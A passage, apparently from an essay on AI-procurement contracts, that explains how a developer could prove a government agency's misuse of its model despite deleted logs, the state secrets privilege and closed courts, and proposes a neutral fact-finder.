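Suppose the dispute reaches a US federal court, and the agency's log for the office has 10,000 fewer entries than its tree heads recorded. Rule 37(e) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure covers electronic records that a party should have kept for a lawsuit it was in or could foresee. The rule applies if the party failed to take reasonable steps to keep the records and they cannot be restored or replaced. The written notice fixes a date after which the agency could clearly foresee a lawsuit.

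If the neutral custodian has a readable copy of the missing entries, the court can use it and the rule does not apply. If there is no copy and an employee forgot to turn off scheduled deletion, the judge can order only what is needed to repair the harm to the developer, such as letting the developer present evidence about the loss.

A judge may presume that the missing entries would have hurt the agency's case (an "adverse inference") only after finding that the agency meant to deprive the developer of them. With that finding, the judge can even decide the whole case against the agency. But intent is hard to prove, especially when the deletion happened on a network the developer cannot access.

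The contract could therefore include its own presumption. For example, if entries disappear after a notice, the agency would have to show from other records that they were harmless. Because this rule would affect careless officials as well as dishonest ones, the penalty should be smaller than for a proven breach.

If the agency withholds records that still exist, the developer can ask the judge to order the agency to produce them. The agency can avoid such an order if it has a valid privilege. If the agency disobeys the order, the judge can treat the disputed fact as established, without first finding that the agency meant to hide it.

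The burden of proof decides who loses when the evidence is missing or evenly balanced. The party making a claim normally has to show that it is more likely than not to be true. A developer alleging misuse would therefore have to prove it, and a government that ended the contract by alleging the supplier had defaulted would have to prove the default.

### When the evidence is secret

Courts sometimes let a judge see evidence that one party may not see. In Britain, the Justice and Security Act 2013 allows this in civil cases involving national security. A security-cleared lawyer, called a special advocate, represents the excluded party's interests in the closed hearing. After seeing the secret material, the advocate generally cannot discuss the case with that party without permission. An advocate for the developer might therefore see that the agency called a set of requests "routine translation",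 but be unable to ask the developer's engineers whether that was plausible.

The United States has no general procedure like this for civil cases, although some statutes allow secret evidence. The 2018 law that Hegseth used against Anthropic lets the government give the court classified material that the company never sees.

The government can also keep evidence out of a case entirely by claiming the state secrets privilege. The Supreme Court set out the modern rule in United States v. Reynolds in 1953, after the widows of three civilians killed in a military plane crash asked for the accident report. The head of the department must personally consider the matter and formally claim the privilege. The judge then decides whether disclosure would pose a reasonable danger to national security, sometimes without reading the document. In Reynolds, the justices upheld the Air Force's refusal without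 reading the report. The report, which became public decades later, described maintenance failures and contained no obvious technical secrets.

The state secrets privilege can leave both sides of a contract dispute without a remedy. In 1988 the Navy hired General Dynamics and McDonnell Douglas to develop the A-12, a stealth aircraft. In 1991 it ended the contract for default and demanded back about $1.35 billion. The companies said the government had caused their delays by not sharing what it already knew about stealth technology. The courts could not examine this defense without exposing secrets. In 2011 the Supreme Court left both sides where they were when the suit began, so the Navy could not recover its money through the courts and the companies could not collect the $1.2 billion they said it owed them.

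The hypothetical developer's evidence consists of the contract, the former employee's account and a set of tree heads. If the agency successfully claimed the privilege over its log, the developer could not prove that any resident's name was in it. The former employee might also be barred from testifying about classified work. Because the developer bears the burden of proof, it would probably lose even if the accusation were true.

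The neutral reviewer should examine the log before anyone files a lawsuit. The agency's security officers could then clear a one-sentence finding for release, such as "The office profiled more than 200 residents in May without a court order." The contract could make this finding count as proof if the agency later withholds the log. A court might not enforce such a term against a claim of privilege, but the agency would find it harder to argue that a sentence its own officers had released was secret.

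### Whether a government would accept a neutral

Governments have serious reasons not to let an outsider rule on military facts. An outsider could leak secrets, misunderstand an operation, or delay one by asking for records partway through. The Department refused even to accept a supplier's usage policy, and the D.C. Circuit was reluctant to have judges manage the Department's choice of AI in wartime. The superpowers also left neutrals out of the SCC.

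A neutral party, however, can decide what happened without deciding whether the operation was right. In 2014 the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons sent a fact-finding mission to Syria to establish whether anyone had used chemical weapons there, but not who had used them. In the invented case, the neutral party would count residents and court orders. The government and its courts would still decide whether those residents deserved the agency's attention.

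Governments already let some outsiders judge an agency's secret conduct. Britain's Investigatory Powers Tribunal hears complaints against the intelligence agencies, largely in secret. A person who loses may learn only that the tribunal did not find in their favor. The tribunal's members are senior judges and lawyers, and a government would accept someone like them much more readily than an employee of an AI company.

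Facts and judgments are harder to separate in some disputes. To decide whether a weapon attacked "without a human decision", the neutral fact-finder has to know how much a tired officer understood when approving a target in four seconds. The parties could reduce this problem by agreeing in advance which factual questions the fact-finder will answer, such as whether a person approved each target and how long that person had to look at it. They would then argue about what the answers mean either in court or when they negotiate the next contract.

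The neutral should have no power to stop an operation or switch off a model. A finding against the agency could lead to a payment or a correction, or allow the developer to end the contract after, say, 180 days. A senior official could postpone the neutral's work for up to 90 days by certifying in writing that it would interfere with current operations. The developer would lose no evidence during the delay if the agency had preserved the log on the day of the notice.
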